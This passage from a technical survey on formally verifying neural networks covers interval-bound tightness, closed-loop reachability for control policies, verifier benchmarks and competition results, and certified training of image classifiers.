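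This condition is a severe restriction if no weight is zero. For example, a robot with two driven wheels should speed up both wheels to correct an error in distance, but speed up one and slow down the other to correct an error in heading. The condition rules out this pattern of three positive responses and one negative, because the signs of any three entries in a two-by-two block of the overall map determine the sign of the fourth. With d inputs and d outputs, a designer can choose only 2d − 1 of the d² signs freely. A network can avoid this restriction by sending distance and heading through separate hidden neurons, which makes some weights zero and leaves only one path from each input to each output.

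ReLU networks have a local version of tightness. If no neuron is at its switching point for a given input, every neuron keeps its state throughout a small enough box around that input. The network is affine there, and the formula applies after deleting the inactive neurons. In the two-neuron policy from the first section, both neurons are active at the centre of the box, and the action near the centre is 2x₂. The formula gives a tightness of 2/4, or 0.5, compared with 0.67 on the full box, where the neurons switch.

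For an untrained network with two layers of independent, zero-mean Gaussian weights and n hidden neurons, the formula gives a ratio of expected half-widths close to √(π/(2n)). The ratio shrinks as n grows because a sum of n random terms with mixed signs grows like √n, while the sum of their magnitudes grows like n. With 500 hidden neurons the ratio is about 0.056, so the IBP box is about 18 times too wide.

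Depth lowers the ratio even more. Mao and colleagues prove that the ratio for L layers is at most the two-layer value for the width of the narrowest hidden layer, raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋. A seven-layer network of width 500 therefore has a ratio below 0.0002 at initialization. Starting with smaller weights does not change the ratio. For two-layer ReLU networks, the ratio is larger by a factor that approaches √2 as the width grows.

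Narrow layers cause a different problem. They can enlarge the boxes around data points even when the network reproduces every point exactly. Suppose the data lie in a random ten-dimensional subspace of a very high-dimensional space, and a linear network compresses them to ten neurons and reconstructs them perfectly. An input box of half-width ε then produces an output box whose half-width averages 2.5ε under the best possible box calculation and 6.4ε under IBP.

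Mao and colleagues also prove that IBP training raises tightness, under restrictive assumptions. The network must be linear, and the loss must be cross-entropy, a standard classification loss, computed on the IBP output box. The tightness must be the same for every pair of input and output. A change in the weights must also affect the true map much less than the IBP map. An effect at most 1/(1 + 4M) times as large is small enough, where M is the largest row sum of |W_L ⋯ W₁|. This factor is 0.2 for M = 1 and 0.024 for M = 10.

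To first order, a small gradient step that reduces the extra loss from using a box instead of a single input does not reduce tightness. The ordinary loss also contributes to the gradient, and its contribution could reduce tightness.

The proofs in both papers by Mao and co-authors now have formal versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The conclusions therefore follow from the stated assumptions, but experiments are needed to test whether a trained network satisfies them.

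### Bounds along a recurrence

A closed loop acts like a very deep network that reuses the same layers at every step. Xie and Alanwar give the matching formula for a linear system that multiplies its state by a matrix A at each step and adds a bounded disturbance. A disturbance from k steps ago contributes |Aᵏ| times its size to the smallest box around the reachable set, but |A|ᵏ times its size to the IBP box.

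Redrawn boxes stay exact across steps if reversing the sign of some state variables gives all the entries of A the same sign, as they do for the diagonal and non-negative matrices from the previous section. When A has no zero entries and disturbances affect every variable, they stay exact for no other matrices.

That excludes some of the simplest controllers. Take a point mass with position x and velocity v, a time step of 0.1, and a policy that pushes it towards x = 0 while damping its motion:

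x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1v(t)

v(t+1) = −0.1x(t) + 0.8v(t)

In the long run the state shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step, but the redrawn boxes grow by a factor of 1.041. The growth factor stays above 1 for every linear policy that responds to position, because the new position range always has the full width of the old one plus a share of the velocity range, which in turn includes a share of the position range.

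A change of coordinates does fix it. If the verifier tracks x and s = x + v, the same loop becomes

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.1s(t)

s(t+1) = 0.9s(t)

In the new variables there are no negative entries, so redrawing the boxes loses nothing, and they shrink to zero. The conversion may enlarge the initial set, but only once. For this system, no amount of training on the original boxes could achieve what the change of variables does.

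Nonlinear systems can behave in the same way. The recurrent network from the previous section has an IBP box that grows to a width of at least 0.94, however small its input range ε. Xie and Alanwar prove that the number of steps this takes grows with the logarithm of 1/ε. For very small ε, each tenfold reduction adds about 13 steps. After any fixed number of steps, however, the box's width shrinks to zero as ε does, so proofs over a limited horizon remain possible.

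In a stack of recurrent layers with non-negative diagonal updates, the box width provably stays below a constant times ε at every length, provided ε is small enough. The constant may be extremely large.

One theorem bears directly on training with a bound-size penalty. Suppose a memory variable keeps a fraction a of its value at each step and takes the remaining 1 − a from an input that is uncertain by ε. After K steps its uncertainty is ε(1 − aᴷ), and in the long run it is ε. At a = 0.9, the uncertainty after 24 steps is 0.92ε. At a = 0.999 it is 0.024ε, although the long-run value is still ε. Training on a 24-step horizon can therefore reduce the penalty by slowing the memory down, without making the system any safer later on.

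Xie and Alanwar prove this for the recurrent layers of two sequence models, Mamba and minGRU. A policy with a similar memory could exploit the same loophole. They propose computing the penalty from the box to which the bounds converge, or from a bound that covers every horizon.

### What remains open for nonlinear loops

Most of these results don't cover a drone or a unicycle controlled by a neural-network policy. Near any one state, a matrix approximately describes the loop, but the matrix changes with the state, so the verifier has to allow for a range of matrices at every step. Xie and Alanwar prove that boxes still lose no precision across steps if the matrix entries are never negative and vary independently within fixed ranges. A policy that steers back and forth around a target will usually violate that condition.

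The limit of π/2 on the error of discs, from the previous section, applies only when the rotation at each step is known. If the rotation angle can vary, as it would when the turning rate depends on the state, no single constant limits the error. Xie and Alanwar leave open which shape, if any, would keep the error bounded for such a system.

The universal-approximation theorem guarantees that a policy exists with nearly exact bounds on its actions, but not that the bounds of the loop are nearly exact. The theorem on IBP training doesn't cover a loss summed over many steps, where the gradient passes through the dynamics as well as the policy. Whether training can keep the bounds of a nonlinear loop small therefore has to be tested by experiment.

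## Verifier benchmarks: what more computation recovers after training

Nobody would need to train policies for verification if a better verifier could prove ordinary policies safe with a reasonable amount of computation. Researchers have tested this on trained networks, using tighter relaxations, smaller cases and more computing time.

### The convex relaxation barrier

The full triangle relaxation takes much longer to run than CROWN because the verifier has to solve linear programs instead of evaluating formulas. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues measured how much this extra computation improves verification. They solved two linear programs for each hidden neuron, one for its lower bound and one for its upper bound, then used both bounds in the next layer. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on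 a cluster of 1,000 nodes.

Most of the networks classified handwritten digits. A classifier's robust error is the share of test images it gets wrong after some permitted change, here a change of at most ε in each pixel. An attack gives a lower limit on the robust error, because the classifier does get wrong every image on which the attack succeeds. A verifier gives an upper limit, because some images it fails to prove robust may still be robust.

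The table gives these limits as percentages for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The exact solver had a time limit of one hour.

| Training | ε | Error on unchanged images | Attack (lower limit) | Exact solver (upper limit) | Full triangle (upper limit) | Fast relaxation (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 2.05 | 20.37 | 48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 3.33 | 15.86 | 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
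| On a verifier's bounds | 0.1 | 4.09 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |

For both the ordinary network and the one trained on attacked images, the full triangle closed only about 18 per cent of the gap between the fast relaxation and the attack. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to every method that relaxes each ReLU separately as a function of its own input. They also proved that verifiers based on the dual of the optimisation problem have the same limit.

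The training method made a larger difference than the choice of verifier. At ε = 0.1, the fast relaxation gave an upper limit of 18 per cent on robust error for the network trained on bounds, while the exact solver got no lower than 34 per cent for the network trained on attacked images. Training on bounds raised the error on unchanged images by less than one percentage point. It also made exact verification easier, so the solver finished within its time limit and gave that network's true robust error, 14.45 per cent.

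Networks trained on bounds make more errors on unchanged digits as the permitted change grows. At ε = 0.3, one such network misclassified 39 per cent of the unchanged digits.

Salman and colleagues also looked for the largest change that each method could certify, using ten images per dataset. On the digits, the smallest successful attack was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified change for networks trained normally or on attacked images, and less than 1.5 times as large for networks trained on bounds. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it was 1.5 to 2 times as large for every kind of training. Part of each gap may come from the attack, which doesn't always find the smallest harmful change.

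### Relaxations that pass the barrier

The triangle relaxation treats a ReLU as a function of one number, z, and ignores the inputs that produced z. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, relax the ReLU together with the weighted sum before it. Take the neuron

h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

with both inputs between 0 and 1. Here z lies between −1 and 1, so the upper line of the triangle gives h ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂). At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 this allows h to be 0.5, although the true value is 0. The new relaxation has two upper limits instead, h ≤ x₁ and h ≤ x₂, and they give exactly 0 at that point.

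A neuron with ten inputs can have up to 1,260 of these limits, and one with a hundred inputs can have up to about 5 × 10³⁰. The verifier adds them only as needed, because it can find the limit that a given point violates most in time proportional to the number of inputs.

On image classifiers, a fast version of this method certified more images than the best possible verifier based on the triangle. In several cases, the new methods also beat kPoly, a slower method that bounds groups of neurons jointly.

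Semidefinite relaxations also pass the barrier. The output h of a ReLU is the only number that satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0

The verifier treats every product of two variables as a new unknown and arranges these unknowns in a matrix. It requires this matrix to be positive semidefinite, which is a convex condition that any matrix of actual products satisfies. This captures interactions between neurons in the same layer, but large matrices make the problem slow to solve. Salman and colleagues also note that the triangle relaxation gives a tighter bound when a layer has a single neuron.

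### Branch-and-bound

Branch-and-bound can keep the cheap relaxation and apply it to smaller problems. The verifier starts with a list that contains only the original problem, then repeats these steps:

1. Take a case from the list and bound it.
2. If the bounds prove the property for this case, discard the case.
3. Otherwise, test some points in the case. If one of them violates the property, stop and report it.
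4. If none does, split the case in two and put both halves on the list.

An empty list means that the property holds for the original problem.

The policy from the second section, y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), illustrates two ways to split. The state x lies between −1 and 1, and the action y is safe below 1.5. The true maximum of y is 1, but IBP gives an upper bound of 2.

**Splitting the input.** The verifier cuts the range of x at 0. IBP proves the negative half safe with an upper bound of 1, but its upper bound for the positive half is still 2. On any piece of the positive half with width w, the bound is 1 + w, so the pieces must be narrower than 0.5. Repeated halving completes the proof with five pieces, after nine bound calculations.

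**Splitting a neuron.** Only the neuron ReLU(x) is undecided, so the verifier can treat its two states as separate cases. If the neuron is active, the action is (x + 1) − x = 1. If it is inactive, the action is x + 1, which is at most 1 because x ≤ 0 in this case. The verifier has to use this condition, because x + 1 reaches 2 on the full range of x.

The verifier α,β-CROWN includes such conditions in its bounds without calling a linear-program solver. In the inactive case, −βx is never negative for any β of at least 0, so adding it to the upper bound is sound:

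y ≤ x + 1 − βx

With β = 1, the right-hand side equals 1 for every x. The α in the tool's name refers to the slopes of the lower lines, which the tool also optimises. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the tool also adds cutting planes, extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation further.

The number of cases can grow exponentially. Cutting each of d input variables into k pieces gives kᵈ boxes. With ten pieces per variable, that is 100 boxes for two variables and a million for six. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 inputs, so even halving each one gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes, far too many to check. Splitting neurons avoids this dependence on the number of inputs, but n undecided neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases, which is over a billion for n = 30.

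Most searches need far fewer cases than this, because the verifier splits only where its bounds fail, and fixing one neuron's state often fixes others. The best way to split depends on the problem. PyRAT, another verifier in the competition, splits the inputs of small networks and the neurons of larger ones. A third tool, CORA, splits both at once.

Simulation can help choose the splits. Everett describes a method that samples the network's outputs and refines the piece whose computed bound extends furthest beyond them. It stops refining a piece once its bound lies within the sampled range. The samples only determine which pieces to refine, so the final bound is still sound.

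### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP compares verifiers every year on shared problems. In 2026, eleven teams competed on 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided instance earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

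α,β-CROWN came first. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, came ninth of 13. It looks for a counterexample, runs CROWN with fixed and then optimised slopes, and never splits a problem. It finished ahead of nnenum, a complete verifier, but nnenum entered only 12 benchmarks and SuperSimple entered all of them. The ranking therefore reflects coverage as well as strength.

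The best tool on a benchmark gets 100 points no matter how few instances it solves, so the scores do not measure how many problems remain unsolved. Some benchmarks also leave out the easy cases. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, for example, excludes images that plain CROWN can verify.

The proposer of one benchmark measured how often a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, fails on six image classifiers trained for certification. Before the competition, the proposer ran it on 10,000 properties of each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. The verifier left 2,994 of the 60,000 properties undecided and spent almost 35 days of running time on them.

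The share of undecided properties ranged from 1.3 to 14.3 per cent. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, the verifier proved 66.0 per cent of images robust for a standard network and left 6.6 per cent undecided, so the true figure is between 66.0 and 72.6 per cent. For a wider network, it proved 60.3 per cent robust and left 14.3 per cent undecided, which puts the true figure between 60.3 and 74.6 per cent. Either network could therefore be the more robust, so certified training had not removed the need for a strong verifier.

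How hard a network is to verify also depends on its form. A benchmark called Relusplitter converts a network into one that computes the same function but has more undecided neurons and is harder to verify.

The control benchmarks have far fewer inputs than those for images:

| Benchmark | Task | Inputs | Parameters | Instances | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Turn advice to avoid aircraft collisions | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 116 seconds |
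| LinearizeNN | Steering an aircraft along a taxiway | 4 | 203,000 | 60 | 15 minutes |
| Cersyve | Safety certificates for control systems | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | about 90 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 | Image classification | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | about 100 seconds |
| VGGNet16 | Image classification | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes |

The ACAS Xu problems illustrate the progress in verification. When they were first published, solving one took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The competition now allows about two minutes for each problem.

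None of these control benchmarks follows a trajectory over many steps. ACAS Xu and LinearizeNN check single decisions, and Cersyve checks one-step conditions that together imply safety at later steps. Step-wise verification is common, and all but one of the formal approaches in the main table of the survey by Marzari and colleagues use it. A separate competition, the neural-network category of ARCH-COMP, covers closed loops.

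### Bounding one step or several steps at once

In a closed loop, the verifier can also choose how to compute bounds over multiple steps. The usual method, which *POLAR-Express* (2023) describes, starts each step from the outer bound computed for the previous step. The alternative treats several steps as one deep network and bounds its output directly from the initial set. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) calls the first method concrete reachability and the second symbolic reachability.

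Multiplying the six update matrices before bounding gives the exact half-width at step 6 for the 45° policy from the second section, so the proof no longer fails at that step. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) applies the same idea to verifiers that work backwards from a target.

The tighter bound takes more time and memory. CROWN's running time grows with the square of the number of layers, so bounding T steps as one network takes about T times as long as bounding them one at a time.

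Exact methods can require far more computation. A policy with ten ReLUs has at most 1,024 activation patterns in one step, but six steps together have up to 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸. *Polyhedral Enclosures* uses integer programs and identifies scalability as the symbolic method's main difficulty. It reduces the computation by tracking which state variables affect one another and leaving out irrelevant parts of the model.

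*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) divides the current set into cells, bounds a fixed number of steps together from each cell, and combines the results into the next starting set. This compromise limits both the depth of each calculation and the number of times the verifier computes a new starting set.

### How much time a tighter closed-loop bound takes

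Everett's comparison on the double integrator, discussed in the second section, also included semidefinite bounds. The table shows the reported errors converted into tightness, measured by area.

| Method | Running time (seconds) | Tightness by area |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds | 0.017 | 0.0006 |
| Linear bounds, 16 pieces | 0.263 | 0.029 |
| Semidefinite bounds | 42.6 | 0.005 |
| Semidefinite bounds, 16 pieces | 670 | 0.077 |

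Splitting the initial set tightened the bounds more than switching to the semidefinite relaxation did. Linear bounds on 16 pieces were over 5 times tighter than semidefinite bounds on the whole set and took less than a hundredth of the time to compute, as *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) had also reported. Using both gave the tightest bounds, but the final box was still 13 times too large in area, and computing it took 11 minutes for a system with two state variables.

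Splitting works best when only a few state variables are uncertain. Entesari and Fazlyab tested it on a quadrotor with six state variables, using a policy with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. For each time step, they treated all the steps up to that point as one network and applied branch-and-bound to the initial set.

They also changed the shape of the bound at every step. Their adaptive polytopes are flat-sided regions whose faces follow the directions in which the policy and the dynamics stretch the set. For each layer, the method computes from the weights how the face directions change, then drops any that are nearly parallel to another. It solves one optimisation problem per face to find how far out that face must lie.

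The quadrotor calculation covered 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds of flight. It took 214 seconds and solved 426 optimisation problems. An earlier branch-and-bound method by the same group took 2,170 seconds. Linear bounds with simulation-guided splitting took 19 seconds but gave looser sets. Linear bounds on a uniform grid had not finished after 27 hours.

The adaptive polytopes fitted closely around the true sets, but the initial set was very small. The three positions varied by 0.01 to 0.05 in either direction, and the three velocities by 0.0001. Entesari and Fazlyab expect the number of pieces to limit their method when there are more inputs. The method also took more than three minutes to bound 1.2 seconds of flight, which is too slow to recompute the bounds during operation.

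### Choosing a smaller policy

A designer can also pick a network small enough for a precise verifier. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a wheeled robot that has to reach a goal among eight obstacles. It sets the policy's hidden width to 26 so that POLAR, the Taylor-model tool from the first section, can analyse the network.

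The small policy reached the goal in 98.3 per cent of simulated trials. But He and colleagues used the same network width for every method they compared, so the results don't show whether a larger network would have done better. They list the restriction to compact networks as a limitation of their approach.

He and colleagues used POLAR to compute bounds on the robot's speed and turning rate when each observation could be wrong by up to 0.01. They then simulated nine actions within these bounds, each for one control interval, and counted a state as safe if none of them led to a collision. By this measure, 99.1 per cent of the states were safe, but a policy trained without any safety constraint reached 98.4 per cent. The bounds on the actions are guaranteed, but the collision check covers only nine actions and one interval, so it doesn't prove that the closed loop is safe.

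Even for this small network, POLAR took an average of 2.5 seconds per state on ten processor threads, or 3.8 minutes per trajectory. He et al. suggest penalizing wide bounds during training, but their training ran for 7,000 episodes, and checking each episode once at that speed would take about 18 days. To handle larger policies, they propose compressing the network and speeding up verification with graphics processors.

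## Training experiments on image classifiers and other stand-alone networks

Image classifiers provide the best-controlled evidence that training changes what a verifier that uses little compute can prove. Researchers can train the same network on the same images with different losses, then run the same verifier on each result. They usually report standard accuracy, the share of unchanged test images that the network labels correctly, and certified accuracy, the share for which a verifier also proves that the label stays correct under every permitted change, here a change of at most ε in each pixel.

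### The certified-training loss

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is

ln(1 + Σ exp(sᵢ − s_y))

where s_y is the score of the correct class and the sum runs over the other classes i. Certified training uses the same formula, but replaces s_y with its lower bound and each sᵢ with its upper bound over the whole box of permitted images.

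Suppose there are two classes, and on the unchanged image the correct one scores 2 and the wrong one 0. The ordinary loss is 0.13. If the bounds put the correct score between 1 and 3 and the wrong one between −1.5 and 1.5, the wrong score could exceed the correct one by at most 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and the certified loss, computed from this worst-case difference, is 0.97. Once training pushes the certified loss below ln 2, or about 0.69, the worst-case difference is negative and the verifier has proved the label.

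Because the bounds are sound, the certified loss is never lower than the loss on the worst permitted image. Adversarial training instead uses the most harmful image that an attack finds. Its loss may be too low, because the attack can miss the worst image.

An untrained network's IBP bounds are so loose that the certified loss is of little use at the full box size, so training starts with a box of zero width and widens it gradually. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes the usual schedule. After a few epochs (passes through the training images) with the ordinary loss, ε grows exponentially for the first quarter of the widening phase, then linearly to its final value. Gowal and colleagues, who introduced the method, needed hundreds of epochs for this phase, during which they also gradually shifted the training objective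 from the ordinary loss to the certified one. Later work shortened the schedule by starting with smaller network weights, which keep the initial bounds from growing very wide.

### The paradox of certified training

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that a tighter relaxation is usually no better for training, even though it proves more about a given network. They trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with five different relaxations, then certified each trained network at ε = 0.3 with the relaxation used to train it.

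The strength column in the table comes from a separate test on an ordinary network. It gives the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε, so a higher value means a tighter relaxation. It is not the tightness ratio used elsewhere.

| Relaxation | Strength on an ordinary network | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity | Certified accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8 |
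| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4 |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2 |

The hBox relaxation tracks decided neurons exactly and uses IBP bounds for undecided ones. CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the hidden layers and CROWN for the final bound. IBP also came first in four of the five other combinations of dataset and network that Jovanović and colleagues tried. In the fifth, which used one of two networks tested on a set of clothing images, CROWN-IBP led by 0.7 percentage points.

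Gradient descent must have found worse weights for hBox than for IBP, because hBox ended three points behind despite being provably tighter. Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, the best certified accuracy any network can reach with it is at least as high. On the network that does best under the looser relaxation, the tighter one certifies all the same images, and some other network may do better still. With a perfect optimiser, hBox would therefore have at least matched IBP, so tightness itself cannot explain the gap.

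**Discontinuity.** A small change in the weights can make some bounds jump. Take an input x between −1 and 1 and a network with one trainable number w:

y = ReLU(x + w) + 1

For w between −1 and 1 the neuron is undecided, and the true minimum of y is 1. When w is just below 0, CROWN's area rule sets the lower slope to 0, and the lower bound is 1. When w is just above 0, the rule sets the slope to 1, and the lower bound is w. The bound drops from 1 to 0 as w rises past 0, but its gradient just before the drop is zero, so gradient descent can step across the drop. IBP gives the exact value of 1 on both sides, so CROWN is not always tighter than IBP.

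With hBox, the jump comes when a neuron becomes decided. If two neurons both compute ReLU(x + w) and the output is their difference, the true output is always 0. While the neurons are undecided, hBox gives a lower bound of −1 − w, which falls towards −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 it jumps to the exact value, 0. An optimiser set to raise the lower bound will reduce w and move away from the solution.

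Jovanović and colleagues also analyzed sensitivity, which is how the output bound changes when the first-layer weights move a distance δ along the gradient. For IBP, the bound is piecewise linear in δ. CROWN's upper line has slope u/(u − l), where l and u are bounds on the neuron's input that also depend on δ, and later layers multiply and add such ratios. With two hidden layers and 100 neurons in every layer, the bound can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000, according to their formula. This is a worst-case limit, but even a much lower degree can create many local optima in which gradient descent gets stuck. Fast-Lin's loss is continuous, so they attribute its poor result to high sensitivity.

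The evidence for discontinuity is stronger, because Jovanović and colleagues tested it directly by loosening IBP in two ways. One version widened every interval by 1 at each end before each ReLU. The other added between 0 and 1 at each end, which made it strictly tighter, but the amount added jumped as the interval's limits changed. With few jumps, the tighter version certified 81.8 per cent of digits, against 80.0 per cent for the constant version. With a thousand times as many jumps, it averaged 57.0 per cent over four runs. They did not run a similar test for sensitivity.

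None of the repaired versions of the tight relaxations beat IBP. Setting CROWN's lower slope to 1 for every undecided neuron removes the jump in the example, but creates another where a neuron becomes inactive. Using the same line for inactive neurons removes that jump too, but makes the bounds much looser.

### How tight trained networks are, and what it costs

Mao and colleagues, whose theory of propagation tightness is described above, also measured tightness in trained networks. They compared five training methods on CIFAR-10 with the same four-layer convolutional network. COLT runs adversarial attacks inside relaxed regions of the network's hidden layers and uses no IBP bounds. IBP-R adds a light IBP-based penalty to adversarial training. The accuracies for these two methods come from earlier publications. SABR, another of the five, is explained below.

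| Training method | ε | Standard accuracy (%) | Tightness | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 81.2 | 0.001 | not reported |
| COLT | 2/255 | 78.4 | 0.009 | 60.7 |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 78.2 | 0.033 | 62.0 |
| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6 | 0.182 | 57.7 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0 | 0.803 | 51.3 |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 69.3 | 0.007 | not reported |
| COLT | 8/255 | 51.7 | 0.057 | 26.7 |
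| IBP-R | 8/255 | 51.4 | 0.124 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2 | 0.950 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2 | 0.977 | 31.0 |

At a perturbation radius of 8/255, the IBP box is about 140 times too wide after adversarial training but only 2 per cent too wide after IBP training. IBP training can thus remove nearly all the looseness, but standard accuracy falls from 69.3 to 42.2 per cent.

These are local values, calculated for very small boxes around each image. In a check on a small digit classifier, they differed from the exact tightness by at most 0.5 per cent for boxes up to the training size, and by 2.2 per cent for boxes twice as large.

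Standard accuracy falls as tightness rises at both box sizes, which fits the theory that exact IBP bounds restrict what a network can compute. Certified accuracy relates to tightness differently at each box size. At 2/255, IBP-R, with a tightness of 0.033, certified 62.0 per cent of images, while IBP, with a tightness of 0.803, certified 51.3 per cent. At 8/255, the two methods with tightness above 0.9 certified the most.

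Certified accuracy also depends on the network's depth and width. When Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers. Widening the networks kept improving results, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Doubling the width of a seven-layer network raised SABR's certified accuracy at 2/255 from 62.8 to 63.3 per cent on the test images.

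### Smaller boxes and mixed losses

Two methods deliberately train on a loss that is not a sound bound. SABR, by Müller and colleagues, first runs an attack to find a harmful image inside the permitted box. It then applies IBP only to a small box around that image, with a half-width of λε. At λ = 1 this is ordinary IBP training, and at λ = 0 it is adversarial training. MTL-IBP, by De Palma and colleagues, keeps the full box but mixes the two losses:

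α × (IBP loss) + (1 − α) × (loss on the attacked image)

Neither loss correctly accounts for every permitted image, so a low value during training is not a proof. The final proof does not depend on either loss, because a sound verifier checks the finished network on the full box.

Both methods benefit from doing less to remove looseness that a later verifier could handle. The full IBP loss penalises a network for loose bounds even where no permitted image causes an error, and training to reduce that penalty restricts the weights. When Mao and colleagues varied only λ, smaller boxes sharply reduced tightness but raised both standard and certified accuracy, until tightness fell below 0.5 at λ = 0.4. Across different values of ε, the size of the box that went through IBP affected tightness much more than ε itself.

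A very small amount of IBP can be enough to make a network verifiable. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) varied the weight of the IBP term in a similar mixed loss from 5 per cent down to 0.05 per cent. Standard accuracy rose as the weight fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but dropped sharply once there was too little IBP to make the network verifiable.

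Maximally tight bounds are therefore the wrong target for training, at least when a strong verifier is available afterwards. Most of the certified accuracies above come from complete verifiers, which may spend minutes on one image. Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with published settings for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and certified them with CROWN alone. Plain IBP training then gave a higher certified accuracy (53.2 per cent) than MTL-IBP (50.1) or SABR (46.3). With complete verification, the published figures are 63.2 per cent for MTL-IBP and 62.8 for SABR. No verifier could certify more than 57.5 per cent for the IBP network, because attacks succeeded on too many images.

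The best tightness thus depends on the verifier that will check the finished network. A designer who can run only a single pass of relaxed bounds needs a tighter network than they would choose from the published rankings.

### The state of certified training in 2026

Many published comparisons depended on how carefully the researchers had tuned each method. Kaulen and colleagues ran 300 automated trials per method on each benchmark and kept the settings that no other setting beat on both standard and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the older CROWN-IBP method's standard accuracy rose from the published 71.5 per cent to 76.8 per cent, and its certified accuracy rose from 54.0 to 59.9 per cent. Plain IBP also improved when more of its training used the ordinary loss. For several methods, it was important to train with a larger ε than the one used in the test.

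Progress in certified accuracy at ε = 8/255 has stalled. After tuning, IBP reached 35.4 per cent, MTL-IBP 35.3 and SABR 35.0. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.5 points as noise, based on repeated training runs. The newer methods' standard accuracy was still three to four points higher at these settings. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, tuned IBP certified 94.0 per cent, as much as any newer method.

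Most of these figures are somewhat too high because researchers in this field usually tune their settings on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments, for comparability. When they tuned on separate images, every method did worse at 2/255.

The newest gains come from distillation, in which a student network learns partly by imitating a teacher network. In De Palma (2026), *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, the teacher has the same architecture as the student but had only adversarial training. The student minimises a mixed loss plus the squared distance between its last hidden layer and the teacher's. Over six runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this raised standard accuracy from 79.8 to 81.6 per cent and certified accuracy from 63.5 to 64.4 per cent. At 8/255, only the gain in standard accuracy was statistically significant.

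The teachers show that a network can be far more robust than a verifier can prove. At 2/255, one teacher withstood a strong set of attacks on 73 per cent of the test images, and its student on 71 per cent. But a complete verifier, given up to ten minutes per image, certified the teacher on only 1.2 per cent of 500 images and the student on 64.4 per cent.

Melis and colleagues train the student to imitate the teacher's class probabilities instead of its hidden layer. They give the student attacked images and the teacher unchanged ones. When both received unchanged images, in a test without IBP loss, the student's accuracy under attack was only 31 per cent, compared with the teacher's 72. Their full method, AD-CERT, has the highest certified accuracy for a ReLU network in both CIFAR-10 rows below. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

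| Benchmark | Method | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | IBP, retuned | 98.5 | 94.0 | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2 | 65.1 | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.7 | 35.8 | Melis and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.8 | 30.7 | Kaulen and colleagues |

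SortNet, which is not a ReLU network, does better at 8/255, with 40.4 per cent certified. Its architecture guarantees that no output changes by more than the largest change in any pixel.

Small differences between these methods are not reliable. When Melis and colleagues reran De Palma's method with their own teacher and training set-up, its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.8 per cent, compared with 64.6 per cent originally.

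Even a perfect verifier could raise AD-CERT's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 3.3 points at 2/255 and 0.9 points at 8/255, because AD-CERT withstood attacks on only 68.4 and 36.7 per cent of images. Most failures to certify an image therefore reflect real errors by the network.

### Penalties on the relaxation itself

Certified training rewards a network for good bounds on its final output. Another approach is to penalise whatever makes the verifier's calculation difficult inside the network, such as undecided neurons. Xiao and colleagues did this with a penalty for each neuron with input limits l and u:

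−tanh(1 + lu)

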